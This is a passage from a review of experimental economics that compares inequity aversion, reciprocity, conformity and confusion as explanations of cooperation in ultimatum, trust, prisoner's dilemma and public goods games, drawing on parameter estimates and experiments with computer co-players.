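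Bruhin and colleagues report that Kerschbamer found about 20% of 92 Austrian students to be inequity averse. When he and Daniel Müller tested 3,500 members of the German Internet Panel, about two thirds were. Participants in both samples could choose equal splits, so the difference suggests that students are unusual.

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a representative sample of the Dutch population. They combined choices in ultimatum games with proposers' stated beliefs about how likely each offer was to be accepted. Using these beliefs addresses the difficulty with β in the original calibration, and the model predicted choices much better with them than under the assumption that proposers' beliefs were correct. They also added the square of the payoff gap to Fehr and Schmidt's function, which allowed the tenth dollar of disadvantage to hurt less than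 the first, and their estimates suggested that it did.

They found considerable inequity aversion, but less among young and highly educated people. Bruhin and colleagues object that the model ruled out altruism and pure selfishness from the start, which may have inflated the estimate of inequity aversion. This objection applies less to the comparison between age groups, since the model restricted everyone in the same way.

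### Where the noise comes in

The estimates also depend on how a researcher thinks errors arise. Breitmoser (2012), in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, compares three kinds of model:

- **Random behaviour:** the player works out her best choice and then deviates from it by accident.
- **Random taste:** her weight on the other person's payoff fluctuates, and she always makes the best choice for her current weight.
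- **Random utility:** she misjudges the value of each option. The logit rule belongs here.

Suppose a giver with $10 can either keep it all or split it equally, and she keeps it all nine times and splits it once. If the split was an accident of the first kind, we know only that her β is below 0.5. If her β varies between choices with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average is about 0.37. Under the logit rule, her β is 0.28 if λ is 1 and 0.39 if λ is 2.

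Breitmoser tested these models on Andreoni and Miller's giving data and on a public goods experiment with 32 subjects. He fitted each model to some of the decision tasks and checked its predictions on the rest. Random utility models identified the same motives reliably across tasks, but random behaviour and random taste models did not. The ordinary logit rule still fitted badly when there were dozens of options, because it could not reproduce how tightly choices clustered around the best one. His preferred model allows for this clustering by treating neighbouring options as similar. Bruhin and colleagues used a random utility model with only two options per choice, so this problem should affect their estimates less.

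### Estimates from 40 articles

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for many estimates coming from the same study.

| | α (behind) | β (ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the 1999 calibration | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Weighted mean of published estimates | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval | 0.30 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
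| Weighted mean after correcting for publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Estimates at or below zero | 57 of 145 | 21 of 144 |

The original calibration's average β was therefore close to later estimates, but its α was nearly twice as high. In 83 of the 140 cases with both parameters, β was at least as large as α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

Nunnari and Pozzi found signs that studies with imprecise, unexpected results were missing, but both means remained clearly positive after they corrected for this. They saw no compelling evidence of publication bias, partly because many of the missing values would imply bizarre preferences and some experiments could not have produced such values.

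An average can also fail to describe any individual player. When Nunnari and Pozzi combined the three types from the first session of Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, the mean α was −0.04, close to a selfish player's, even though one subject in eight strongly disliked being behind. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player with the average β of 0.33 would defect against someone certain to cooperate, but 40% of people in the original calibration had a β of 0.6 and would cooperate.

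These numbers don't all measure the same thing. *Inferring Hidden Motives* points out that if a model leaves out a motive, its other parameters absorb the effect. The estimates also depend on how the task is described. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) estimated a β of 0.194 with neutral instructions, but 0.099 when the instructions described the same choices as a market.

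Nunnari and Pozzi found the largest difference between types of task. The average α was 0.24 when subjects chose between divisions of money, and 0.83 in games where the other player also made a move. In an ultimatum game, these values imply that responders would reject offers below 16% and 31% respectively. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α is higher in games because it captures reciprocity as well as a dislike of being behind. A responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer for making it.

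## Do players respond to outcomes or to intentions?

A responder who turns down 2 when the proposer would keep 8 may dislike the unequal split. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she rejects it if her α is above 0.33. Or she may be angry that the proposer chose to treat her badly, and give up 2 to make him lose 8. Both explanations fit her rejection, but they predict different behavior when the proposer's options change. If she cares only about who gets what, she will treat an 8/2 offer the same way whatever else he could have offered, whereas if she is responding to an unkind act, those alternatives matter.

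### How intention-based theories define kindness

In 1993, Matthew Rabin proposed a theory of this kind for games in which two players move at the same time. It measures a player's kindness by comparing the payoff he gives his co-player with the payoffs he could have given her. The benchmark is halfway between the highest and lowest of these, leaving out options that hurt one player without helping the other. His kindness is the payoff he gives her minus the benchmark, divided by the full range of payoffs he could have given her.

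In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a co-player who expects her to cooperate can give her 3 points by cooperating or none by defecting. The benchmark is 1.5, so his kindness is 0.5 if he cooperates and −0.5 if he defects. It takes the same two values if he expects her to defect, when he can give her 5 or 1. Her utility is

U = vx + k_his × (1 + k_hers)

where x is her payoff, v is the value of a point to her, k_his is how kind she thinks he is being, and k_hers is how kind she is to him. The table shows her utility when v = 0.2.

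| What she believes | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates and expects her to cooperate | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| He defects and expects her to defect | −0.75 | −0.05 |

She does better by matching what she expects him to do. If both players have these preferences, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With higher stakes, kindness counts for less, and at v = 1 she defects whatever she expects him to do.

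Rabin's theory does not suit games in which players take turns, because it fixes their beliefs at the start. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published a version in 2004 in which players update their beliefs after every move. Unlike Rabin, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger do not divide kindness by the range of payoffs.

Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma take turns, and he cooperates first. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability q, he expects her to earn 5 − 2q. If he had defected, she would have defected too and earned 1. The benchmark is the average of these two payoffs, 3 − q, and his kindness is the amount by which her expected payoff exceeds it, 2 − q. His cooperation is therefore kinder if he is sure she will defect (a kindness of 2) than if he is sure she will cooperate (a kindness of 1). She cannot see q, so her reaction depends on her belief about his belief.

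In this theory, her utility is her own payoff plus Y × his kindness × her kindness, where Y is how much she cares about reciprocity. Her kindness is 1.5 if she repays him and −1.5 if she does not. She repays him if 3Y(2 − q) is greater than 2, where q is how likely she thinks he thought she was to repay. Y must therefore be above 0.67 if she thinks he was sure she would repay, but only above 0.33 if she thinks he expected her not to.

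### Unkind people and unfair outcomes

In a model that David Levine published in 1998, players care about what sort of person they are facing, and moves matter because they reveal it. If a is a player's own altruism and b is her co-player's, both between −1 and 1, her utility is

U = x + y(a + hb)/(1 + h)

where y is the co-player's payoff and h, between 0 and 1, is how much his altruism matters to her.

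A responder with a = −0.1 and h = 0.5 rejects an 8/2 offer if she thinks the proposer's b is below −0.55, but accepts it if she thinks his b is zero. The offer itself gives her evidence about the proposer's b, because a proposer who expects responders to reject 8/2 half the time, but never to reject 5/5, chooses 8/2 only if he puts a weight below −0.25 on the responder's payoff.

In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) combine intentions with a concern for outcomes. They asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of divisions of 10 francs, from −100 to 100, and varied which other divisions the proposer could have chosen. When he could have chosen any division, students rated an 8/2 offer −71.9 on average. When 8/2 was his only option, they still rated it −31.5, although he could not have intended anything by it.

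In their model, kindness is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor. For an 8/2 offer, the factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder. If he had no alternative, the factor is z, a constant between 0 and 1 that is specific to each responder. A responder with z = 1 cares only about outcomes, and one with z = 0 reacts only to deliberate acts.

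### Four games with the same offer

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tests whether responders' reactions to an offer depend on what else the proposer could have offered. In four small ultimatum games, the proposer could always offer 8/2, and only the other option changed. The table compares the rejection rates with the students' ratings and with the kindness of an 8/2 offer under two of the theories, assuming that the proposer expected the responder to accept either offer.

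| Offer passed over | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Students' rating of 8/2 | Kindness in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory | Kindness in Falk and Fischbacher's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −70.6* | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −47.7 | −3 | −6z |
| None | 18% | −31.5 | 0 | −6z |
| 10/0 | 9% | −9.1* | 1 | −6z |

(*In the questionnaire, the proposer could also have offered 2/8 in the first case. In the last case, all his alternatives gave the responder less than 2.)

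A responder who cares only about outcomes would behave the same way in all four games, so inequity aversion cannot explain these differences. The theory based purely on intentions also fails. It implies that the proposer is unkindest when he passes over 2/8, but responders were more forgiving when the alternative would have put him that far behind. It also gives no reason to reject an offer that the proposer had to make. Falk and Fischbacher's theory correctly separates the game with the equal split from the other three, but does not distinguish among those three. The students' ratings put all four games in the same order as the rejection rates.

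If the 18% who rejected a forced offer did so because they disliked the outcome, that dislike accounts for about two fifths of the 44% who rejected 8/2 when an equal split was available, and the proposer's choice accounts for the rest. But the two effects do not simply add up, since only 9% rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0. Responders seem to give proposers some credit for avoiding a worse offer.

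### Letting dice make the first move

A proposer with only one option still appears to make an offer. In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) ran a cleaner test, using a different game and letting dice choose the first move. Both players started with 12 points. The first mover could take up to 6 points from the second mover or give her up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. She could then send him points or spend her own to punish him, and each point she spent on punishment removed 3 of his.

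One group of 33 second movers responded to a person's choice, while another group of 23 responded to a roll of the dice. The researchers set the odds to match how often people had made each move in an earlier experiment, and told both groups these odds. Otherwise, second movers might have been angry that the dice were unfair.

| | A person chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Average change to the first mover's points after he took 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
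| Average change to the first mover's points after he gave 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |
| Average response to each extra point given | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Second movers who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

At least a quarter of the second movers who faced a person said they would take 18 points or more off someone who took 6 from them. A deduction of 18 leaves both players with nothing. Inequity aversion could also produce this punishment, because each point spent on it narrows the gap between the players by 2, which is worthwhile for anyone with an α above 0.5, so the evidence that intentions matter comes from the comparison with the dice.

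Judging by the slopes in the third row, outcomes alone account for about a quarter of the response, and the fact that a person chose the move accounts for the rest. The estimate for outcomes has a standard error of 0.16, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as a half. The method may also understate this share, because second movers stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move, and people may resent bad luck only when it happens to them.

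Several earlier studies, including James Cox's comparison of three related games, found little or no effect of intentions on rewards. Falk and colleagues suggest that first movers in some of those studies could choose how generous to be but could not do any harm, so their intentions were not obvious enough. Rewards left the total payoff unchanged in the dice experiment, but in some of the earlier studies rewarding a kind act raised it, so people who cared about the total had a reason to give rewards regardless of the first mover's intentions.

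The experiment is also evidence against theories that use one parameter for both rewarding and punishing. Among second movers who faced a person, 40% did both, 21% only rewarded and 15% only punished.

Letting dice choose the first mover's action does not separate intentions from Levine's types, because a random move reveals neither the player's intentions nor his type. To separate them, a researcher could first show the second mover that her co-player is spiteful and then let dice choose his move. Levine's model predicts that she will still treat him more harshly because he is spiteful, while a theory based on intentions does not.

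### Repeated games with visible intentions

Accidents can also make an outcome differ from what a player intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used the noisy prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a computer reverses one intended move in eight. This time, players saw both the move their co-player intended and the move the computer carried out. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the co-player gained either 3 or 8.

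Cooperation rose to about the level seen in games without noise. More than two thirds of subjects appeared to use strategies that responded to intentions and ignored outcomes. When the benefit of cooperating was low, about 15% of subjects were punitive and treated an accidental defection as a real one. When it was high, about 19% were tolerant and overlooked an attempted defection that the computer had turned into cooperation.

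This is weaker evidence of a taste for reciprocity than the one-shot experiments provide, because selfish players also have reason to judge intentions in a repeated game. Punishing an accident can end profitable cooperation, while ignoring a failed attempt to defect encourages another. Rand and colleagues suggest that people's concern with intentions in one-shot games could be a habit that benefits them in repeated ones.

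The experiment also helps explain the lenient strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues found when intentions were hidden. When subjects could see intentions, more of them used simple strategies that depended on nothing earlier than the last round. Many of those who had waited for a second defection before retaliating were probably trying to work out whether the first was deliberate.

### Why these theories are hard to estimate

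A researcher can estimate α from a responder's choices and the payoffs alone, but to estimate Y he also has to know what she thinks the other player expected of her. If she repays cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma and he doesn't ask about her beliefs, he can conclude only that her Y is above 0.33. He could instead assume that her beliefs are correct, as in equilibrium, and estimate Y from how often she repays, but he will get the wrong estimate if her beliefs are mistaken. Under this assumption, a second mover with a Y of 0.5 repays cooperation two times in three, because at that rate she is indifferent between repaying and defecting.

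The same preferences may also allow several equilibria. In Rabin's theory, for example, two people who care about kindness may both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they expect. If both defect, they make the same moves as two selfish players.

In the dice game, a second mover's beliefs can even justify punishing the first mover more for taking less. Suppose she believes that he expects her to spend 6 points punishing him if he takes 5, but nothing if he takes 6. He then expects to leave her with 12 − 5 − 6 = 1 point by taking 5 and with 6 points by taking 6, so taking 6 is the kinder act.

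When a person chose the first move, 24% of second movers responded unsystematically, mostly by rewarding one gift and punishing a larger one. These players may have been confused, but their choices are also consistent with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory if they held unusual beliefs. Falk and colleagues did not ask subjects for their beliefs, including their beliefs about other people's beliefs, and acknowledge that a proper test of the theory requires this.

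### Do moral concerns explain rejections?

Some responders may reject low offers on principle. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a moral player as one who asks, "What if everyone acted as I do?" Each player decides what to offer and what to accept before learning which role she will have. She puts a weight κ on the payoff she would get if her co-player followed the same rule she does, and 1 − κ on the payoff she actually expects. She also dislikes earning less than her co-player, and α measures how much.

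In this model, morality alone never gives her a reason to reject a positive offer. If she turned down offers as high as her own, a world of people like her would end up with nothing. She rejects low offers only if α is positive, which Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite. But morality makes her more demanding if she already dislikes being behind. If utility is linear in money and she would offer at least as much herself, the lowest share she accepts is

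s = α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With an α of 0.33, she accepts offers of 20% or more if κ is zero, and 29% or more if κ is 0.5. In the imagined world where everyone acts as she does, a higher threshold loses her no money as long as she would accept her own offer. A higher κ reduces the weight on the money she actually gives up by rejecting an offer, so she is more willing to reject low offers.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what their model predicts for real people, using estimates for 96 subjects from an earlier experiment with simpler games. The predicted threshold averaged about 3% of the money, or 1% without moral concerns. In another study, subjects' actual thresholds averaged 33%. Morality improves the prediction slightly, but the two motives together predict less than a tenth of the observed threshold. They regard the exercise as qualitative because the earlier experiment differed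 from their model in several ways. They attribute the low predictions partly to the experiment's simpler games, in which subjects rarely rejected anything. Even when the proposer kept 85 and offered 15, 81% accepted, although rejecting would have given each player 10.

In the model, a responder must dislike being behind to reject an offer, but doesn't need to have moral concern. The model leaves out reciprocity, however. In all the ultimatum games used for the estimates, a proposer who made an unequal offer could have offered an equal split of 50 each. A responder who rejected the unequal offer out of anger at that choice would get a higher estimated α.

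## Which different motives predict the same moves?

Two people play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and both cooperate in every round that an observer sees. In any of these rounds, each could earn 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. At least five motives would lead a player to cooperate anyway, and the two players may have different ones.

### Five explanations for one record

- **Altruism.** If she values each of her co-player's points at *a* times one of her own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5. She cooperates if *a* is at least 2/3.
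- **Inequity aversion.** As calculated earlier, she cooperates if β is at least 0.4 and she is sure that her co-player will cooperate.
- **Self-interest.** If she thinks her co-player is using grim trigger, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). She cooperates if δ is at least 0.5.
- **Conformity.** If cooperating is the norm and breaking it costs her *c*, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − *c*. She cooperates if *c* is at least 2.
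- **Confusion.** Suppose she thinks that defecting on a cooperator pays 2 instead of 5. She then believes that the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate (3 against 2) and the best reply to defection is to defect (1 against 0). She cooperates if she thinks her co-player is at least 50% likely to.

These thresholds assume that each motive acts alone. A player with an *a* of 1/3 who also loses 1 by breaking the norm values both options at 4, although neither motive would be nearly enough by itself.

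The next table shows what each player would do in other situations. Each player expects her co-player to cooperate in the one-shot game and the known last round, and to keep defecting after he has defected. In the single-round game against a computer, the computer is certain to cooperate and nobody receives its points.

| Motive | One-shot game | After a defection | Known last round | Against a computer |
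|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Inequity aversion | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Self-interest | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Conformity | Cooperates | Depends on the norm | Cooperates | Depends on the norm |
| Confusion | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A known last round separates only the selfish player from the others. The altruist can be identified after the other player defects, because she still cooperates: cooperating is then worth 5*a* to her and defecting only 1 + *a*. Play against a computer separates the confused player from the altruist and the inequity-averse player.

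The conformist, whose norm is to do as others do, is harder to identify. She behaves exactly like the inequity-averse player if she thinks the norm applies only to people, and exactly like the confused player if she applies it to computers as well.

Players can also be confused in many ways. For example, a player who mistakes the second number in each cell of the payoff table for her own payoff would think that cooperating always earns her more, and would cooperate even after the other player defects.

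The selfish player's row depends on what the computer does. In a repeated game against a program that plays grim trigger, she has the same reason to cooperate as she would against a person. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment in which subjects knew they faced such a program, so they did not have to guess its strategy.

Human players can misjudge each other without anyone noticing. A selfish player may cooperate because she fears retaliation from an altruist who would never retaliate. She could earn 5 points in every round by defecting, but unless she tries it, neither she nor the observer will find out.

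### Selfish players who imitate cooperative ones

Suppose two selfish players know how many rounds of a prisoners' dilemma they will play, and each knows the other is selfish. By the usual argument, they should never cooperate. Both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player can explain this.

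In their main model, Rose and Colin are both selfish, but Colin thinks there is a probability *q* that Rose can only play tit-for-tat. If we rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1, then defecting on a cooperator is worth 2 and cooperating with a defector is worth −0.5.

1. If Rose ever departs from tit-for-tat, Colin learns that she is selfish, and both defect from then on. Defecting on a cooperating Colin therefore earns her at most 2 in total.
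2. If she has not departed from it, Colin can cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. With *n* rounds left, this earns him *n* if she really is a tit-for-tat player and at least −0.5 if she is not. He can therefore expect at least *qn* − 0.5. If he has just defected, he can still expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) − 1.
3. If Rose keeps playing tit-for-tat, her total never falls more than 2.5 behind Colin's. By cooperating now, she gets at least −0.5 in this round and *q*(*n* − 2) − 3.5 in the rest of the game.
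4. Imitating tit-for-tat is therefore better for her whenever *q*(*n* − 2) − 4 is greater than 2, which means whenever more than 2 + 6/*q* rounds remain.

If Colin thinks there is a 10% chance that Rose is a tit-for-tat player, she will imitate one as long as more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. Even if Colin were certain that Rose was a tit-for-tat player, the formula would give 8 rounds, although he should then defect only in the last one. But the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in almost every round.

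Even if Colin knows that Rose is selfish, she will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, as long as she is not sure that he knows. He will pretend to be fooled because he benefits too.

Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as someone with a β above 0.4 does. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last few rounds. This result is weaker, because both players must have this suspicion and cooperation doesn't last in some other equilibria.

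A few people with social preferences, or just a belief that such people exist, can therefore make a selfish majority look cooperative until near the end of a finitely repeated game. But a late defection does not prove that a player was selfish all along, because an inequity-averse player will also defect if she expects her co-player to. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by varying whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The results strongly supported the model.

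### Kindness or confusion?

Most of the evidence on confused players comes from public goods games. In the usual version, a selfish player should contribute nothing. Contributions can't be negative, so any mistake a selfish player makes looks like generosity.

*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) was the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. In each of ten rounds, 120 economics students each divided 60 tokens between themselves and their group of five, which changed every round. A student earned 1 cent for each token she kept. Each token she contributed paid half a cent to every member of the group, including her, so it cost her half a cent and earned the other four 2 cents in total.

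A third of the students received their earnings in the ordinary way. Another third were paid by rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner in the group to 65 cents for the lowest. These students still did best by contributing nothing, but the group could no longer gain by cooperating. The remaining students learned their rank but received ordinary pay, so Andreoni could check whether the information alone made a difference.

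| | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay, rank shown | Paid by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 44% | 23% | 13% |
| Students who contributed something, average round | 72% | 57% | 26% |
| Students who contributed something, last round | 55% | 35% | 8% |

Andreoni counted anyone who contributed under rank pay as confused, and attributed the difference in contributions between the two groups who saw their rank to kindness. Showing players their rank also lowered contributions, and either confusion or kindness could explain that drop. Averaged over the ten rounds, he attributed 33% of cooperation to confusion and 43% to kindness, with 23% unclear. Kindness therefore accounted for between 43% and 67% of cooperation.

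Confusion explained 81% of cooperation in the first round but only 14% in the last, while kindness peaked at 60% in the fifth. Andreoni suggested that students learned the incentives, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others did not respond. His method may overstate confusion. It counted as confused one student under rank pay who chose the best option for half the game and then gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance".

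In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) tested how much people contribute when no one else can benefit. Of their 52 subjects, 20 played in groups of four people, and the other 32 each played with three computers. Before every round, those playing with computers saw how much the computers would contribute and were reminded that they couldn't change it. They still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban therefore attributed 54% of the contributions in the human groups to confusion.

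Contributions fell from 46% to 14% when subjects played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole fall, without assuming any frustrated kindness. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* also favours learning. In that experiment, contributions declined most when subjects had information about their own payoffs, whether or not they also knew what others contributed.

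But the gap between Houser and Kurzban's human and computer groups measures more than kindness. Their five human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player who understood the game could have contributed to keep the others contributing, as Rose does. Houser and Kurzban also acknowledge that some subjects may have given to the computers to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy.

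### Conditional cooperation with computers

Many researchers classify people with a method that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced in 2001. Each subject states how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by her groupmates, so her answers don't depend on what she expects them to contribute. In the original experiment, about half of the subjects were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and a third contributed nothing regardless of what others contributed.

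*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) used this method with 72 people whose groupmates were computers. The subjects divided into the same types, and about half were again conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and the usual test questions before the game did not guarantee understanding. In an Oxford University statement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said many of these people seemed to think generosity would make them money. He argued that the games do not reliably measure motivations.

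Every subject in that part of the experiment played with computers, so the comparison with people relied on earlier studies. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 participants complete the task both with people and with computers that contributed random amounts.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
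| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Never contributed | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 7% of players cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as an inequity-averse player who understood the game would. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both. The 7% figure comes from a strict test, which a player would fail by giving the computers a single token, but the small difference in average contributions also suggests that few players treated people and computers differently.

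The form may encourage matching, since participants must give a separate answer for each amount that the others might contribute. To check this, the researchers gave 64 participants a form with every answer already set to zero, and 58% still changed the answers and cooperated conditionally with the computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues suspect that many people, like the confused player in the prisoner's dilemma above, think the most profitable choice depends on what the others contribute. They also allow that people may have learned to cooperate so thoroughly that they do it even when nobody benefits.

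### How much is conformity?

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure conformity directly. They define it as following what others do regardless of the payoffs, either to comply with a norm or because others may know best. Subjects always played in groups of four people, so every contribution benefited somebody. They changed where the groupmates' contributions came from, removing one possible motive at a time, and measured how strongly subjects matched the number they saw.

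| Number the subject responded to | Motive removed | Share of matching it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Groupmates' own choices | None | |
| Choices by people outside the group, assigned to the groupmates | Reciprocity | Almost none |
| Random contributions, assigned to the groupmates | Conformity | About a tenth |
| Random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | Inequity aversion | About a quarter |

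About two thirds of the matching remained at the last step, when the number did not affect anyone's payoff. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this mainly to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. When they compared separate groups of subjects instead, 59% of the matching remained, and 45% among those who understood the instructions well.

Bardsley and Sausgruber estimated that conformity accounts for a third of conditional cooperation and reciprocity for the rest. Their design did not isolate inequity aversion or confusion, so their figure for reciprocity may include both.

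The estimate of a tenth may be too low if some of the remainder is also conformity. *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* assumes that the task reminds people of a norm of cooperating when others do, and that they treat the average contribution as the right amount to give. A subject who applies such a norm to any number on the screen will also match random numbers, so she will look confused even if she understands the payoffs.

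Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, provide some evidence that matching is more deliberate than copying. They found that strong conditional cooperators matched their groupmates only when doing so raised the group's total earnings. Someone who was simply copying would have matched them in either case, so Fallucchi et al. prefer an explanation based on norms to one based on confusion.

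### The latest exchange

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the 2016 experiment with more training. Subjects had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. This time the types differed significantly between human and computer groups, and people contributed significantly more when playing with humans. Wang and colleagues concluded that choices do reveal motivations, and that people who contributed when playing with computers may mainly have been following social norms.

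Whether the training worked depends on how one measures understanding. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit if the others contributed 30, and at most 4% of subjects got it wrong. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74% of subjects in the second experiment failed the question from 2016, which asks whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. Someone could answer Wang and colleagues' question correctly and still believe that her contribution influences the others in the same round.

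Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that without a comparison group that received the usual instructions, nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion. They also note that Wang and colleagues' subjects still contributed substantial amounts when playing with computers. About 40% of the 2,042 participants in an earlier experiment by Fosgaard and others wrongly answered a question similar to the new one.

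Longer instructions do not reliably prevent misunderstanding. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of online participants understood both the selfish and the group-maximising choice after short instructions, but only 32% did after long ones with numerical examples.

In simpler games, people distinguish much more sharply between humans and machines. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports choices in a dictator game and by the second mover in a reciprocity game. About 30% of participants shared with a human, about 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and only 9% with a machine whose earnings went to nobody. In Burton-Chellew and colleagues' public goods game, 90% of the 845 participants contributed something when playing with people, and 83% did when playing with computers. Many people evidently care who benefits, but the public goods game is a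 poor way to measure how much.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may also have motives other than concern for the other player. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants who knew they were playing a computer cooperated 60% of the time, compared with an average of 47% in 130 earlier one-shot experiments. The samples differ too much to show that people prefer cooperating with computers, but the participants clearly did cooperate when no other person benefited.

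Experiments that mix people and computers in one group are harder to interpret. Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, studied how people respond to bots that always cooperate, and varied whether participants knew about the bots. They found a bias towards helping others, but people still sometimes acted to increase their own profit.

In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which the experimenters described as either a human or an AI. The groupmates' behaviour affected cooperation, but the label did not. Every contribution still benefited two other people, so an altruist or an inequity-averse player had reason to contribute under either label. The label's lack of effect is therefore not evidence that players were confused.

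## Which experiments can separate the motives?

Experimenters can narrow down a player's motives by removing one reason to cooperate and seeing how much cooperation remains. They can remove the partner's chance to respond, the next round, or the partner. When they can't remove a motive, they can try to measure it separately by giving the same players another task or asking them what they expect.

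### Removing the reply

In a trust game, the first mover may send money because he hopes to get some back or because he likes giving. The second mover may return money to repay him, or because she would have shared it anyway. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, proposed separating these motives with three games:

- **Game A** is an ordinary trust game, in which both players start with $10 and the experimenter triples whatever the first mover sends.
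- **Game B** is the same, except that the second mover cannot return anything.
- **Game C** starts each pair with the amounts that a pair in game A had after the first mover's choice. The first mover decides nothing, and the second mover can give him money.

Suppose first movers send $6 on average in game A and $4 in game B. Second movers can't return money in game B, so trust accounts for only the extra $2. A first mover who sends $6 keeps $4, and the second mover then has $10 + $18 = $28. Suppose second movers with $28 return $8 on average, but give only $5 in game C, where the experimenter hands out the same $4 and $28. Reciprocity accounts for the $3 difference, and the other $5 reflects their preferences over the two payoffs.

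EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a teaching page, describes the experiment that Cox published in 2004. In game A, 26 of 32 first movers (81%) sent something, compared with 19 of 30 (63%) in game B. The gap of 18 percentage points does not measure the full effect of trust, because people who would give anyway can send more when they expect a return. In game C, 13 of 32 second movers (41%) gave money to someone who had done nothing for them. Neither the experimenters nor the other subjects could trace a choice to the person who made it, so a wish to look generous to others is unlikely to explain the giving.

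Cox compared the amounts and found evidence of both trust and reciprocity. According to *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006), both explain relatively small fractions of the money sent and returned.

The trust result has held up better than the reciprocity result. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated the three games online with US participants. First movers again sent less when second movers could not return anything, but second movers did not return significantly more to people who had chosen to send them money. In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) had found the same pattern among online workers. In *Trust and reciprocity*, however, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015) found reciprocity with this design once they accounted for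 how unequal the two players were before the second mover's choice.

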